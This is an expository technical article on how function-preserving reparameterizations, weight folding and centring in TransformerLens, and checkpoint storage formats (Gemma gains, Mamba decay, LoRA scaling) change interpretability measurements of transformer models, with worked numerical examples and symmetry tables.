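# How coordinate, sign and storage conventions change interpretability measurements

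## Which rewritings leave a model's behaviour unchanged

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network from the numbers inside it. These numbers are either weights, which are learned in training and then stay the same for every input, or activations, which the network computes each time it runs. Researchers use these numbers to rank the network's components, measure angles between internal directions, count the dimensions a component uses, and list the coordinates that seem to matter most.

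All of these measurements start from one of many ways to write the network down. Two sets of weights can differ in every entry and still produce the same output for every possible input. If a measurement differs between two such sets, part of its value reflects how the network was written down. How serious this is depends on which rewritings the network's design allows. Researchers have worked out most of these rewritings for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

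### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for shrinking language models, describes the rest of the transformer as alternating attention and feed-forward blocks with normalization steps between them.

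An attention block contains several heads, which move information between token positions. With vectors written as rows, a head multiplies the residual vector x by three weight matrices to get a query x W_Q, a key x W_K and a value x W_V. The number of entries in each of these short vectors, often 64 or 128, is the head's width. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another is the attention score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the head uses these to take a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream.

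The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. An input matrix produces a few thousand numbers, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, and an output matrix writes the results back to the stream. Each of these numbers, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, is called a neuron. Older models use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smooth variant. Many newer ones use SwiGLU, which has two input matrices, called "gate" and "up". The block applies a smooth nonlinear function to the gate output only, multiplies the two outputs entry by entry, and returns the result to the stream through a "down" matrix.

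Normalization keeps the stream's vectors at a steady scale. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the entries. Both then usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned offset. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

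### Invariant and equivariant

A function-preserving reparameterization is a change of weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Some authors call it a gauge transformation, a term from physics. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) note that the reversible changes of this sort form a group, because applying two in succession gives another and each can be undone by another. The symmetry group is the set of all such changes of a given kind that an architecture allows. The survey also covers looser notions, such as changes that preserve only the average loss on some data.

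A measure is invariant if it returns the same value after every change in a stated symmetry group. It is equivariant if its value changes in a known way, so that one can map it back. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, write equivariance as F(g·X) = ρ(g)·F(X), where g transforms the input and ρ(g) is the corresponding transformation of the output. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged. If someone reorders the neurons of an MLP, the layer's total activation is invariant, while a list of its ten most active neurons is equivariant. Neuron 17 may now be neuron 203, but anyone who has the reordering can translate the list.

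### Three sources of arbitrariness

Exact symmetries are one of three easily confused reasons why a measurement may depend on convention. An exact symmetry changes the weights without changing the behaviour, so the behaviour gives no basis for choosing one version as the correct one. The remedy is to use an invariant measure or a canonical form, meaning one agreed representative of all the equivalent versions.

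Storage formats are a different problem because there is a correct way to read a checkpoint, the file that holds a trained model, and the code that runs the model determines it. A checkpoint may store a normalization gain separately or already multiplied into the next matrix. It may also store the query, key and value matrices side by side as a single block, or store a matrix transposed. If someone decodes the file wrongly, using an invariant measure will not correct the result.

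The analyst's choices change neither the model's weights nor the file that stores them. For example, an analyst who compares two activation vectors by cosine similarity has to decide whether to subtract the average activation first. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that shifting all the activations by the same amount changes the cosine of the raw vectors but not the cosine after subtraction. Either choice may suit a given question, so the analyst can only state which one was used and check whether the conclusion also holds under the other.

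Sign, storage and coordinate conventions can all affect a single measurement, such as the cosine between the up-branch weights of two SwiGLU neurons. Flipping the sign of one neuron's up and down weights leaves the model's output exactly unchanged but reverses the sign of the cosine. The size of the cosine depends on whether the stored weights have the normalisation gains multiplied in and whether the analyst centres the weight vectors.

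### A worked example

The smallest example of an exact symmetry is a head of width one acting on a residual stream of width one. If the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3, the attention score for positions holding the numbers x and y is (2x)(3y) = 6xy. Multiplying the query weight by ten and dividing the key weight by ten gives (20x)(0.3y), which is still 6xy for all x and y.

| Quantity | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 20 and 0.3 |
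|---|---|---|
| Size of query weight | 2 | 20 |
| Size of key weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sum of the squared weights | 13 | 400.09 |
| Slope of the score in the query weight (x = y = 1) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Slope of the score in the key weight (x = y = 1) | 2 | 20 |
| Either weight times its slope | 6 | 6 |
| Query weight times key weight | 6 | 6 |
| Score at x = 2, y = 5 | 60 | 60 |

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the score responds to a small change in that weight. If a rewriting multiplies a weight by ten and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, it divides the gradient by ten. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows this inverse scaling for heads of any width. Multiplying each weight by its gradient therefore gives the same result before and after the rewriting.

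A second head with query weight 4 and key weight 4 ranks above this one by query weight before the rewriting (4 against 2) but below it afterwards (4 against 20). If the heads are ranked by the product of their two weights, the second head ranks higher both times (16 against 6).

On a computer, rescaling by 0.3 would preserve the outputs only up to rounding, because 0.3 has no exact binary form. Rescaling by powers of two avoids this rounding error. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives an example with two two-by-two matrices that contain six distinct values between them. Rescaling by 2 and 4 reduces these to two distinct values and leaves the product of the matrices exactly unchanged. The entropy of the stored numbers, a measure of how varied they are, falls from 2.5 bits per value to 1.

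### Attention heads

In a head of ordinary width, a matrix takes the place of the single factor of ten. The score between positions x and y is x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ, where the raised T marks a transpose. For any invertible square matrix G of the head's width, replacing W_Q by W_Q G and W_K by W_K (G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this score unchanged. The new product is W_Q G G⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, in which G and G⁻¹ cancel, as Konda (2026) shows in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*. Any bias terms transform along with their matrices. G can rotate the query coordinates, stretch them by different amounts or skew them.

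François and Ravera give a smaller group here, allowing only rotations, because they multiply both queries and keys by the same matrix, which cancels only if it is a rotation (or reflection). Zhao and colleagues let the keys change in the opposite way to the queries and get every invertible matrix, as does van Nierop (2024) in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. For plain attention, the larger group is the right one to test against. Rotations preserve the length of a query vector, so this length would pass the narrower test, but it changes when G stretches the vector.

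Replacing W_V by W_V G and W_O by G⁻¹ W_O also leaves what the head writes to the stream unchanged, and this G can differ from the one applied to queries and keys. These rewritings preserve the QK matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ, which determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix W_V W_O, which determines what it writes. Reordering the heads in a layer also changes nothing, because the layer adds up their outputs.

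There is good evidence that this list is complete for a plain attention layer. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate a theorem for layers whose matrices all have full rank and whose heads all have different QK matrices, which is true of almost every choice of weights. If two such layers compute the same function, they differ only in the order of their heads and by invertible changes inside them. Konda proves that for deep stacks of single-head attention without MLPs, the function determines each layer's score matrix and the combined value map for almost all weights, when these are written in the coordinates of the input. This makes the products sensible to measure, though Konda's stacks are much simpler than a working language model.

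Rotary position embedding (RoPE), the usual way for current open models to represent word order, restricts how queries and keys can be rewritten without changing attention scores. RoPE pairs up a head's coordinates and rotates queries and keys in the plane of each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each plane. The score becomes x W_Q R W_Kᵀ yᵀ, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because R now sits between G and its inverse, they cancel for every distance only if G commutes with all of these rotations. Tran and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both derive that such a G can only rotate and scale each plane separately. This leaves a head of width 128 with 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. Yao and colleagues add that planes turning at equal speeds would allow more freedom. Multiplying all queries by ten and dividing all keys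 by ten is still possible, so the worked example still holds. The value-output pair keeps its full freedom, because R never comes between those matrices.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves that the rotation of queries and keys can then be chosen freely once per group of heads, rather than once per head. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) gives the same rule for rescaling, in both the query-key and value-output pairs.

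Van Nierop counted the redundant directions in whole models, adding the freedom inside heads to that of the residual stream. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 1,473,409 of them, equal to 1.3 percent of its number of weights. The count for the largest of the first LLaMA models, which has 65 billion weights, is 201 million. This is too high because it gives queries and keys their full freedom, which LLaMA's use of RoPE restricts. Allowing one free number per coordinate of each head instead gives about 118 million. These small shares don't show how much the redundancy affects measurements, since a single change of G can alter every entry of a head's query and key matrices.

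### MLP neurons and logits

Reordering the neurons in an MLP doesn't change its output if each neuron keeps its weights and bias. For a permutation matrix P, this means replacing W_in with W_in P and W_out with Pᵀ W_out, and reordering the neurons' biases to match. In a SwiGLU block, each neuron's gate and up weights have to move together.

Whether a neuron also allows rescaling depends on its nonlinear function. For ReLU, multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, so scaling a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This fails for negative c because ReLU would then zero the inputs it used to pass. GELU lacks this scaling property for any c other than 1, so *Same Function, Different Trajectory* leaves rescaling out of its list of symmetries.

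In SwiGLU the up branch does not pass through the nonlinear function, so a neuron's up weights can be multiplied by any nonzero number if its down weights are divided by the same number. Negative numbers work because (−u)(−w) = uw, so the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is arbitrary. The gate weights cannot be rescaled this way, because scaling the input to the nonlinear function does not scale its output by the same factor. Kim and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* state the symmetry only for positive factors, which is enough for their purposes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows any invertible diagonal matrix, and *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* combines such a matrix with a permutation.

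Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so the added constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. Adding one fixed vector to every token's column of the unembedding matrix therefore preserves the probabilities, because it shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount. This change preserves the model's function if the output is defined as the probabilities, but not if it is defined as the logits.

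### The residual stream

The model reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so without normalization, any invertible change of the stream's coordinates could leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The matrices that write to the stream would apply the change, and the ones that read from it would undo it. Normalization restricts which changes are possible, depending on the type of normalization and where the gains are.

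RMSNorm without gains allows the most rewritings. It divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation doesn't change, so normalizing and rotating give the same result in either order. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). Ashkboos and colleagues prove that the network computes the same function if we multiply the embedding, all the output matrices and their biases by Q on the right, and all the input matrices and the unembedding by Qᵀ on the left. The whole network must use the same Q because each layer's output is added to the outputs of earlier layers, so they must all be in the same coordinates.

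Stored gains rule out most rotations. After a rotation Q, the diagonal matrix of gains D would have to become Qᵀ D Q, but the file can store only a diagonal matrix. For example, rotating two coordinates with gains 1 and 3 by 45 degrees gives a matrix with 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in both off-diagonal entries, which no pair of gains can represent. Swapping the two coordinates only swaps their gains, and flipping the sign of either one leaves the gains unchanged. The transformations still allowed are the signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and may flip the sign of each one separately.

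Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that no other rotations leave the model's behaviour unchanged, as long as no two coordinates have identical gains in every normalization layer. Sweeney found no such pair in five public checkpoints, although ties within single layers were common. Folding multiplies each gain into the neighbouring weight matrix, so the gain is no longer a separate parameter, and the larger set of rotations again leaves behaviour unchanged.

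LayerNorm allows still fewer rewritings, because it subtracts the mean. The mean depends on one direction in the stream, the vector whose entries are all ones. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason general rotations fail. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and becomes (1, −1) after subtraction. Flipping the sign of its second entry gives (3, −1), which has mean 1 and becomes (2, −2), not the (1, 1) that flipping the same sign in (1, −1) would give. Reversing both signs works, because the mean reverses too. With its gains stored separately, LayerNorm permits only permutations, plus one sign flip of all the coordinates at once. Van Nierop finds that, with the gains set aside, it permits the rotations that leave the all-ones vector fixed.

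Sweeney checked these limits numerically. Random permitted relabellings changed the logits of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed its logits by as much as 105.8.

LayerNorm's restriction on rotations of the residual stream depends partly on how the model is written. Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm form by moving the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the gains into the matrices that read from it. The converted model computes the same function but allows any rotation. A statement about which rewritings a model allows must therefore specify the parameterization.

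*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), the paper that introduced RMSNorm, states that scaling a vector up or down does not change its normalized version. So if every layer normalizes the stream before using it, one can also multiply everything written to the stream by the same positive constant with almost no change in the model's behaviour. The outputs can differ slightly because implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

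### The symmetry table

| Part of the model | Allowed change | Effect on the weights | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key pair, no RoPE | Any invertible G | W_Q → W_Q G, W_K → W_K (G⁻¹)ᵀ | One G per group where heads share keys |
| Query-key pair with RoPE | G that rotates and scales each rotary plane separately | As above | More freedom if planes turn at equal speeds |
| Value-output pair | Any invertible G | W_V → W_V G, W_O → G⁻¹ W_O | One G per group where heads share values |
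| Heads in a layer | Reordering | All four matrices of a head move together | Shared keys and values must stay with their heads |
| MLP neurons | Permutation P | W_in → W_in P, W_out → Pᵀ W_out | Gate and up weights move together |
| ReLU neuron | Scaling by c > 0 | Incoming weights and bias × c, outgoing ÷ c | Fails for GELU |
| SwiGLU neuron | Scaling by c ≠ 0 | Up weights × c, down weights ÷ c | Gate weights stay fixed |
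| Logits | Adding a constant to all | One vector added to every unembedding column | Preserves probabilities only; needs an unembedding separate from the embedding |
| Stream, RMSNorm with folded gains | Any orthogonal Q | Writing matrices × Q, reading matrices preceded by Qᵀ | One Q for the whole network |
| Stream, RMSNorm with separate gains | Signed permutations | As above; gains move without changing sign | Assumes no two coordinates share all their gains |
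| Stream, LayerNorm with gains set aside | Rotations that fix the all-ones vector | As for folded RMSNorm | One rotation for the whole network |
| Stream, LayerNorm with separate gains | Permutations, plus one sign flip of everything | As above; gains and offsets move too, and offsets take the sign | No independent sign flips |
| Stream, either normalization | Scaling by α > 0 | Everything written to the stream × α | Needs normalization before every use and separate embeddings |

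The table does not list every rewriting that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged. Particular weights can have extra symmetries that their architecture does not guarantee, and Zhao and colleagues describe some of these for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0 and bias 0 always outputs zero, and so does one with incoming weight 0 and bias −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other. A measure that passes every test in the table could still fail on a rewriting that uses one of these extra symmetries.

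### When a measure has to be invariant

Let θ be a model's weights, T a function-preserving reparameterization and R a measure. The invariance requirement is R(T(θ)) = R(θ), up to rounding and after translating any labels that T has moved. Kim states it in nearly this form for function-level measurements. Yao and colleagues split the requirement in two. The procedure that extracts an object from the model, such as a direction or a subspace, must be equivariant, and the researcher's claim about the object must be invariant.

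If two sets of weights compute the same function, and a measure gives 5 on one and 50 on the other, neither number can be a fact about the function. Konda makes the same point in terms of inference, stating that one can infer a property of the weights from the function only if that property is constant over all the weights that compute the function.

A measure needs to stay the same under these rewritings only when someone reads it as a property of the function the model computes. Some measures describe the stored numbers instead, such as how well a file compresses or how much rounding error a lower-precision format will cause. Training can depend on the stored numbers too. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* reports that no standard optimizer, the algorithm that updates weights during training, is equivariant to these rewritings, so two copies of a model that behave identically today can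 behave differently after the same further training. A gradient norm can therefore reasonably depend on coordinates when it is used to predict the next update, but that dependence is a problem when the norm is used as evidence that a head is important to what the model does.

Yao and colleagues accept the point, which many practitioners will raise, that training produces one particular set of weights with a definite geometry. But they argue that a property that varies among equivalent weights describes only those weights and the procedure that produced them. A researcher who wants to claim more has to show that the property recurs across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do. They also warn that anyone can trivially satisfy the invariance requirement by declaring a very small symmetry group, so they judge the strength of a claim by the largest group under which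 it holds.

Rosario Freytes (2026) argues in *Architecture Before the Formula* that an operation's role in the larger computation depends on what produces its input and what uses its output, as well as on the function it computes. Which descriptions count as equivalent therefore depends on the question being asked. For instance, adding a block that leaves its input unchanged preserves a transformer's overall function but changes its internal organization. Much of interpretability is about organization, so requiring every claim to hold for all weights with the same overall function would be too strict.

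This limits the requirement, but it does little to justify measures that fail on the rewritings in the table, because those rewritings preserve much more than the final output. A change of G inside a head leaves every attention pattern unchanged, along with every vector the head writes to the stream. Permuting neurons keeps all the neurons and all their connections. A researcher who cares only about mechanism, not input-output behaviour, therefore has the same reason to want a measure that these changes don't affect.

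Kim lists several such changes that widely used compression tools make in practice: they even out the ranges of weights in adjacent layers, shift scale from activations into weights before rounding, and rotate the residual stream before deleting coordinates. The checkpoint behaves as before until rounding or deletion begins, but its coordinates are no longer the ones that training produced.

### The coordinate-free proposal

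The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a much stricter standard, under which interpretability tools should give the same answer in any coordinate system. This standard allows any smooth, reversible transformation of a layer's activations, including nonlinear ones such as a change to polar coordinates, as long as the next layer's function is adjusted to undo it.

Very little structure survives if any change of coordinates is allowed. Near any given point, the only thing that coordinates cannot alter is the rank of the layer's derivative, which is the number of independent quantities that pass through the layer. If a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs computes its outputs from a 22-number summary of its inputs, it does so in every coordinate system. Over the whole space, topology also survives, such as whether the inputs that lead to a given output form a line or a closed loop.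 Sparsity does not survive, because one can always find coordinates in which a layer looks sparse. Wentworth did not think this was enough for interpretability, guessing that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of it, and considered three possible grounds for restricting the transformations: structure in the data, sensitivity to small changes in the weights, and the training process.

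Several people who replied looked to the architecture instead. Functions such as ReLU act on one coordinate at a time, which gives a layer a privileged basis, a set of axes that differ from random directions. The response was that ReLU no longer settles the matter once nonlinear changes of coordinates are allowed. Another reply suggested measuring the inner products of activations across many inputs, which works for rotations but fails for any change that stretches the space. The most useful suggestion was to allow only changes of coordinates that leave the model a neural network of the same form. Statisticians call the resulting question identifiability, and the symmetry table lists the permitted changes. The same reply cautioned that the theorems for ReLU networks do not cover a vanishingly small set of degenerate weights, and that training may push real networks close to that set, as the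 ease of pruning them suggests.

Under this narrower standard, sparsity is partly meaningful again. The rewritings allowed in a ReLU or SwiGLU layer reorder and rescale its neurons, which cannot make a zero activation nonzero. But a residual stream with folded RMSNorm allows any rotation, and a rotation can turn a vector with a single nonzero entry into one with no zeros.

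## Stored weights and the weights the model actually uses

The numbers stored in a checkpoint are often not the ones the model uses in its computation, so an analyst can get different measurements from the same checkpoint depending on which numbers they use. The code that runs the model may add one to a stored number, exponentiate it, or multiply it by a factor from a separate configuration file. A normalization layer's gains also rescale the next matrix's inputs, so that matrix's entries alone do not show how strongly it responds to each coordinate. The stored weight is the number in the file, and the effective weight is the number that results from all these steps.

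When two analysts disagree about a model's weights, one may have misread the file, for example by treating a stored logarithm as the quantity itself. Or both may have read it correctly, but only one folded the gains into the weights. They can distinguish these cases by rebuilding the model from the decoded weights and running it. Correctly read weights reproduce the original probabilities up to rounding, whether or not the gains are folded in, while misread weights generally do not. Analysts who study only the weights and never run the model can miss a misreading that would ruin its output.

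### Folding LayerNorm into the next matrix

The file *further comments*, from the documentation of the interpretability library TransformerLens, splits LayerNorm into four steps. For a stream vector x₀, with gains g and offset b, they are:

1. x₁ = x₀ − mean(x₀)
2. x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)
3. x₃ = x₂ multiplied by g, entry by entry
4. x₄ = x₃ + b

Only the division in step 2 is nonlinear. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal, and let the next layer compute x₄W + c. Substituting gives

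x₄W + c = (x₂D + b)W + c = x₂(DW) + (bW + c).

A layer with matrix DW and bias bW + c therefore gives the same output as the gain, the offset and the original layer together, and LayerNorm keeps only its first two steps. The new bias uses the original W, so code that overwrites W with DW before computing the bias wrongly multiplies the offset by the gains.

The entries of x₂ always sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry in a column of DW does not change the output. We can therefore also simplify DW by subtracting each column's mean from its entries, which is called centring the reading weights.

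In this example, a LayerNorm of width four with gains (2, 1, 1, 0.5) and offset (0, 0, 0, 1) feeds two neurons with no biases of their own.

| Form | Neuron A's weights | Neuron B's weights | Biases of A and B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | (3, 2, 2, 4) | (0, 1, 1, 2) | 0 and 0 | 0.85 |
| Folded | (6, 2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Folded and centred | (3, −1, −1, −1) | (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 and 2 | −1 |

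For the stream vector (4, 4, 2, 2), neuron A receives 8 and neuron B receives 1 in all three forms. Because the entries of x₂ sum to zero, A receives four times the first entry of x₂ plus its bias, and B receives minus that entry plus its bias, so when one neuron's input rises, the other's falls. Only the centred form shows this, while the stored cosine suggests that the neurons respond to nearly the same thing. Neuron A's largest weight also moves from the fourth coordinate to the first.

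Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) apply folding in *From Weights to Concepts*, a study that uses only weights. They analyse the attention heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, by taking the singular value decomposition of each OV matrix. This splits the matrix into perpendicular directions it reads from, perpendicular directions it writes to, and a strength for each read-write pair. Folding replaces W_V W_O with D W_V W_O, which can change all three, so anyone repeating the analysis has to fold as well.

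### Centring the writing weights and the unembedding

If every layer reads the stream through a LayerNorm, nothing uses the mean of a stream vector's entries. One can therefore centre each bias and matrix row that writes to the stream, by subtracting its mean, without changing the model's output. Folding gains leaves the stream's activations unchanged, but centring the writing weights changes them. It removes a component that no layer reads but that contributes to a vector's length in the raw stream.

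The stream then always has mean zero, which let Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a general procedure for deciding which LayerNorms in a network can become RMSNorms without changing the network's function.

Two separate means can be subtracted from the unembedding matrix. The first is the mean of each token's column, which can be removed because the matrix reads from the stream, like the neurons in the example. The second is the mean of each row, taken over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting it shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities don't change.

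The second step fails in models that limit their logits with a smooth cap. With a cap of 30, the model replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30). Logits of 0 and 30 become 0 and 22.8, a gap of 22.8. Adding 30 to both before applying the cap gives 22.8 and 28.9, a gap of only 6.1. TransformerLens turns off centring for such models. For models like GPT-2, which use one stored matrix as both embedding and unembedding, it first makes a separate copy so that centring the unembedding does not also change the embedding.

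Some heads also add a bias b_V to their values. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, averaging the values leaves this bias unchanged, and the output matrix turns it into a constant vector b_V W_O. One can add these constants to the layer's output bias and set the value biases to zero. This keeps the layer's total output the same but removes a constant from each head's output. In a LayerNorm model, part of that constant comes from the normalization offset, which folding had moved into the value bias. Attribution methods can therefore assign the constant to a head before the change and to the layer's output bias after it.

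### Which steps are exact for RMSNorm

According to the comments in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/rms_normalization.py* (2026), RMSNorm normally has no offset to fold. Its gains fold exactly as before. However, centring the reading weights relied on the normalized vector having mean zero, which RMSNorm does not guarantee. If an RMSNorm without gains replaced the LayerNorm in the example, neuron A would get 12.6 from the vector (4, 4, 2, 2) with the folded weights (6, 2, 2, 2) and 1.3 with the centred weights, before its bias is added.

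| Step | What it changes | With LayerNorm | With RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold gains into the next matrix | Reading weights | Exact | Exact |
| Fold the offset into the next bias | Biases | Exact | Normally no offset to fold |
| Centre reading weights | Reading weights | Exact | Changes the function |
| Centre writing weights | Writing weights and the stream | Exact | Changes the function |
| Centre the unembedding over the vocabulary | Logits, but not probabilities | Exact without a logit cap | Exact without a logit cap |
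| Fold value biases | Output of each head | Exact | Exact |

The first four rows assume that the normalization comes immediately before the matrix that reads the stream.

### What TransformerLens does when it loads a model

Researchers use TransformerLens to record and edit a language model's internal activations. Its older loading function, HookedTransformer.from_pretrained, folds the normalization parameters, centres the writing weights and the unembedding, and folds the value biases, unless the user turns these steps off. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lists these defaults and a second function that loads the model without processing.

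Another option, off by default, rewrites the matrices inside each head. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, it takes the singular value decomposition of the OV matrix, puts the singular values into the new value matrix, and makes the output matrix a pure rotation. For queries and keys, it splits the singular values evenly between the two matrices. This replaces the arbitrary matrix G inside a head with a standard choice. With the option off, the processed query and key matrices still depend on G. In a model with RoPE, rewriting the query and key matrices this way would generally change the attention scores, because it mixes coordinates from different rotary planes.

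Version 3.0 reversed the default with a new loader, TransformerBridge, that keeps the weights exactly as they come from Hugging Face, the company that distributes most open models (Larson, *TransformerLens 3.0*, April 2026). Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode`. The old loader still works in version 3 and still processes weights by default, so the library and version alone don't identify which matrices a paper analysed.

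Suppose two researchers measure the query matrix of the same GPT-2 head, one with the old loader and the other with the new one. The old loader multiplies gains into the matrix and subtracts column means, and the new one does neither. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the attention weights keep their names and array shapes, so the same script runs on both without an error. Comparing the two models' predictions won't reveal the difference either, because their probabilities are the same, but composition scores and other weight-based measures can differ.

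TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component's output adds to a token's logit, and warns that raw weights give wrong answers. The warning holds for code that multiplies a component's output directly by the unembedding, which works only if the final normalization gain has already been folded into that matrix. Code that applies the gain itself can use raw weights. Processed logits differ from Hugging Face's because processing centres the unembedding. The page attributes the difference to folding, but folding changes logits only by rounding error. Enabling compatibility mode overwrites the weights, and the user has to reload the model to get the originals back, so the matrices in a notebook can depend on which cells the user has run.

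The loader sometimes overrides a script's settings, so the settings alone don't show which weights the model used. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows the old loader's code in version 3. The loader skips folding with a warning if the file contains no normalization weights, since someone may have saved the model after folding it. It also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Folding would be mathematically valid for these models if the normalization gains were folded into the router and every expert.

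There is still a practical reason not to process the weights of mixture-of-experts models. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains that a tiny rounding difference can make the router pick a different expert, which produces a much larger difference in the output. For Mixtral in half precision, the developers found logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the original implementation. They recommend skipping the processing or using higher precision.

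The defaults also treat model families differently. The old loader centres GPT-2's writing weights because GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, but leaves those of Llama models uncentred because they use RMSNorm. This matters for studies like *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025), which found that "entropy neurons" have larger output weights than other neurons in GPT-2 but smaller ones in Llama-3-8B. Entropy neurons change how spread out the output probabilities are but have little effect on the ranking of tokens. Because the study compared neurons within each model, centring would affect the result only if entropy neurons wrote unusually strongly or weakly along the all-ones direction. One of the study's selection scores is less robust because it measures how much the cosine between a neuron's output weights and each token's unembedding vector varies across tokens, and those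 cosines change when the final gain is folded in or the unembedding is centred.

### Storage formats

Unlike the choice between folded and unfolded weights, each format below has only one correct reading.

| Model or format | Stored | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization in Gemma, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | w | Gain of 1 + w |
| Gemma's embedding matrix | E | E times the square root of the stream's width at the input, E itself at the output |
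| Mamba's decay coefficient | A_log | A = −exp(A_log) |
| LoRA adapter | Matrices A and B | Update of (α/r)BA |
| Rotary planes, Meta's original LLaMA code | Partners next to each other | Coordinates 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on |
| Rotary planes, Hugging Face's LLaMA code | Partners half a head apart | For width 128, coordinates 0 and 64, 1 and 65, and so on |
| GPT-2's matrices in Hugging Face's code | Inputs as rows, outputs as columns | The transpose of PyTorch's usual layout |

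Gemma, Google's family of open models, adds 1 to each stored normalization weight, so a stored −0.2 is a gain of 0.8. Folding in −0.2 directly turns a weight of 5 into −1 instead of 4. A stored 0 is a gain of 1, so the same mistake would delete that coordinate. Other RMSNorm models store the gain itself. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.layer_norm* multiplies by the stored weight without adding anything, so knowing that a model uses RMSNorm is not enough to decode its gains.

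Using the stored weight as the gain, when the gain is one plus the stored weight, affects some measures differently from others. A dot product between two reading vectors squares each coordinate's gain, which removes the sign error but not the error in size. A coordinate with a stored weight of −0.2 has a gain of 0.8, so it should be weighted by 0.64, but the mistake weights it by 0.04. A dot product between a writing vector and a reading vector uses the gain only once, so the sign error remains. If both vectors are (1, 1) and the stored weights are −0.2 and 0.1, the correct result is 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9, and the mistaken one is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1.

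Storing the gain minus one means that weight decay, a common training technique that pulls stored numbers towards zero, pulls the gain towards one. On Ceramic AI's blog, Liu, Costello and Costello recommend the format for this reason and say that it improves accuracy. They also report negative normalization weights in Gemma and take them as evidence that something strange happened in training. If these are stored values, any above −1 represents an ordinary positive gain and needs no such explanation.

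Gemma multiplies each token's embedding vector by the square root of the residual stream's width, about 45 for a width of 2,048, before the first layer. The TransformerLens developers warn that Hugging Face's embedding module already does this, so code that applies the factor again scales the embedding twice.

Mamba is a language model architecture that replaces attention with an internal state that fades over time. At each step, the model multiplies a part of the state by exp(ΔA), where Δ is a positive step size. A has to be negative for the state to fade, so the model stores log(−A) and computes A as −exp(stored value), which is always negative. A stored value of 2.77 means A = −16, so with Δ = 0.1 that part of the state shrinks to 20 percent of its size at each step. Someone who used 2.77 as A would conclude that it grows by 32 percent.

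LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices, A and B, of rank r, to an existing weight matrix. This product is scaled by α/r, where α is stored in the adapter's configuration file, separate from the matrices. With α = 16, the factor is 2 at rank 8 and 0.25 at rank 64, so ignoring it can reverse a comparison of how much two adapters change a model. Some adapters divide α by the square root of r instead, which gives a factor of 2 at rank 64. As with a head's value and output matrices, A and B can change without changing their product, so their individual entries are arbitrary even when the file is read correctly.

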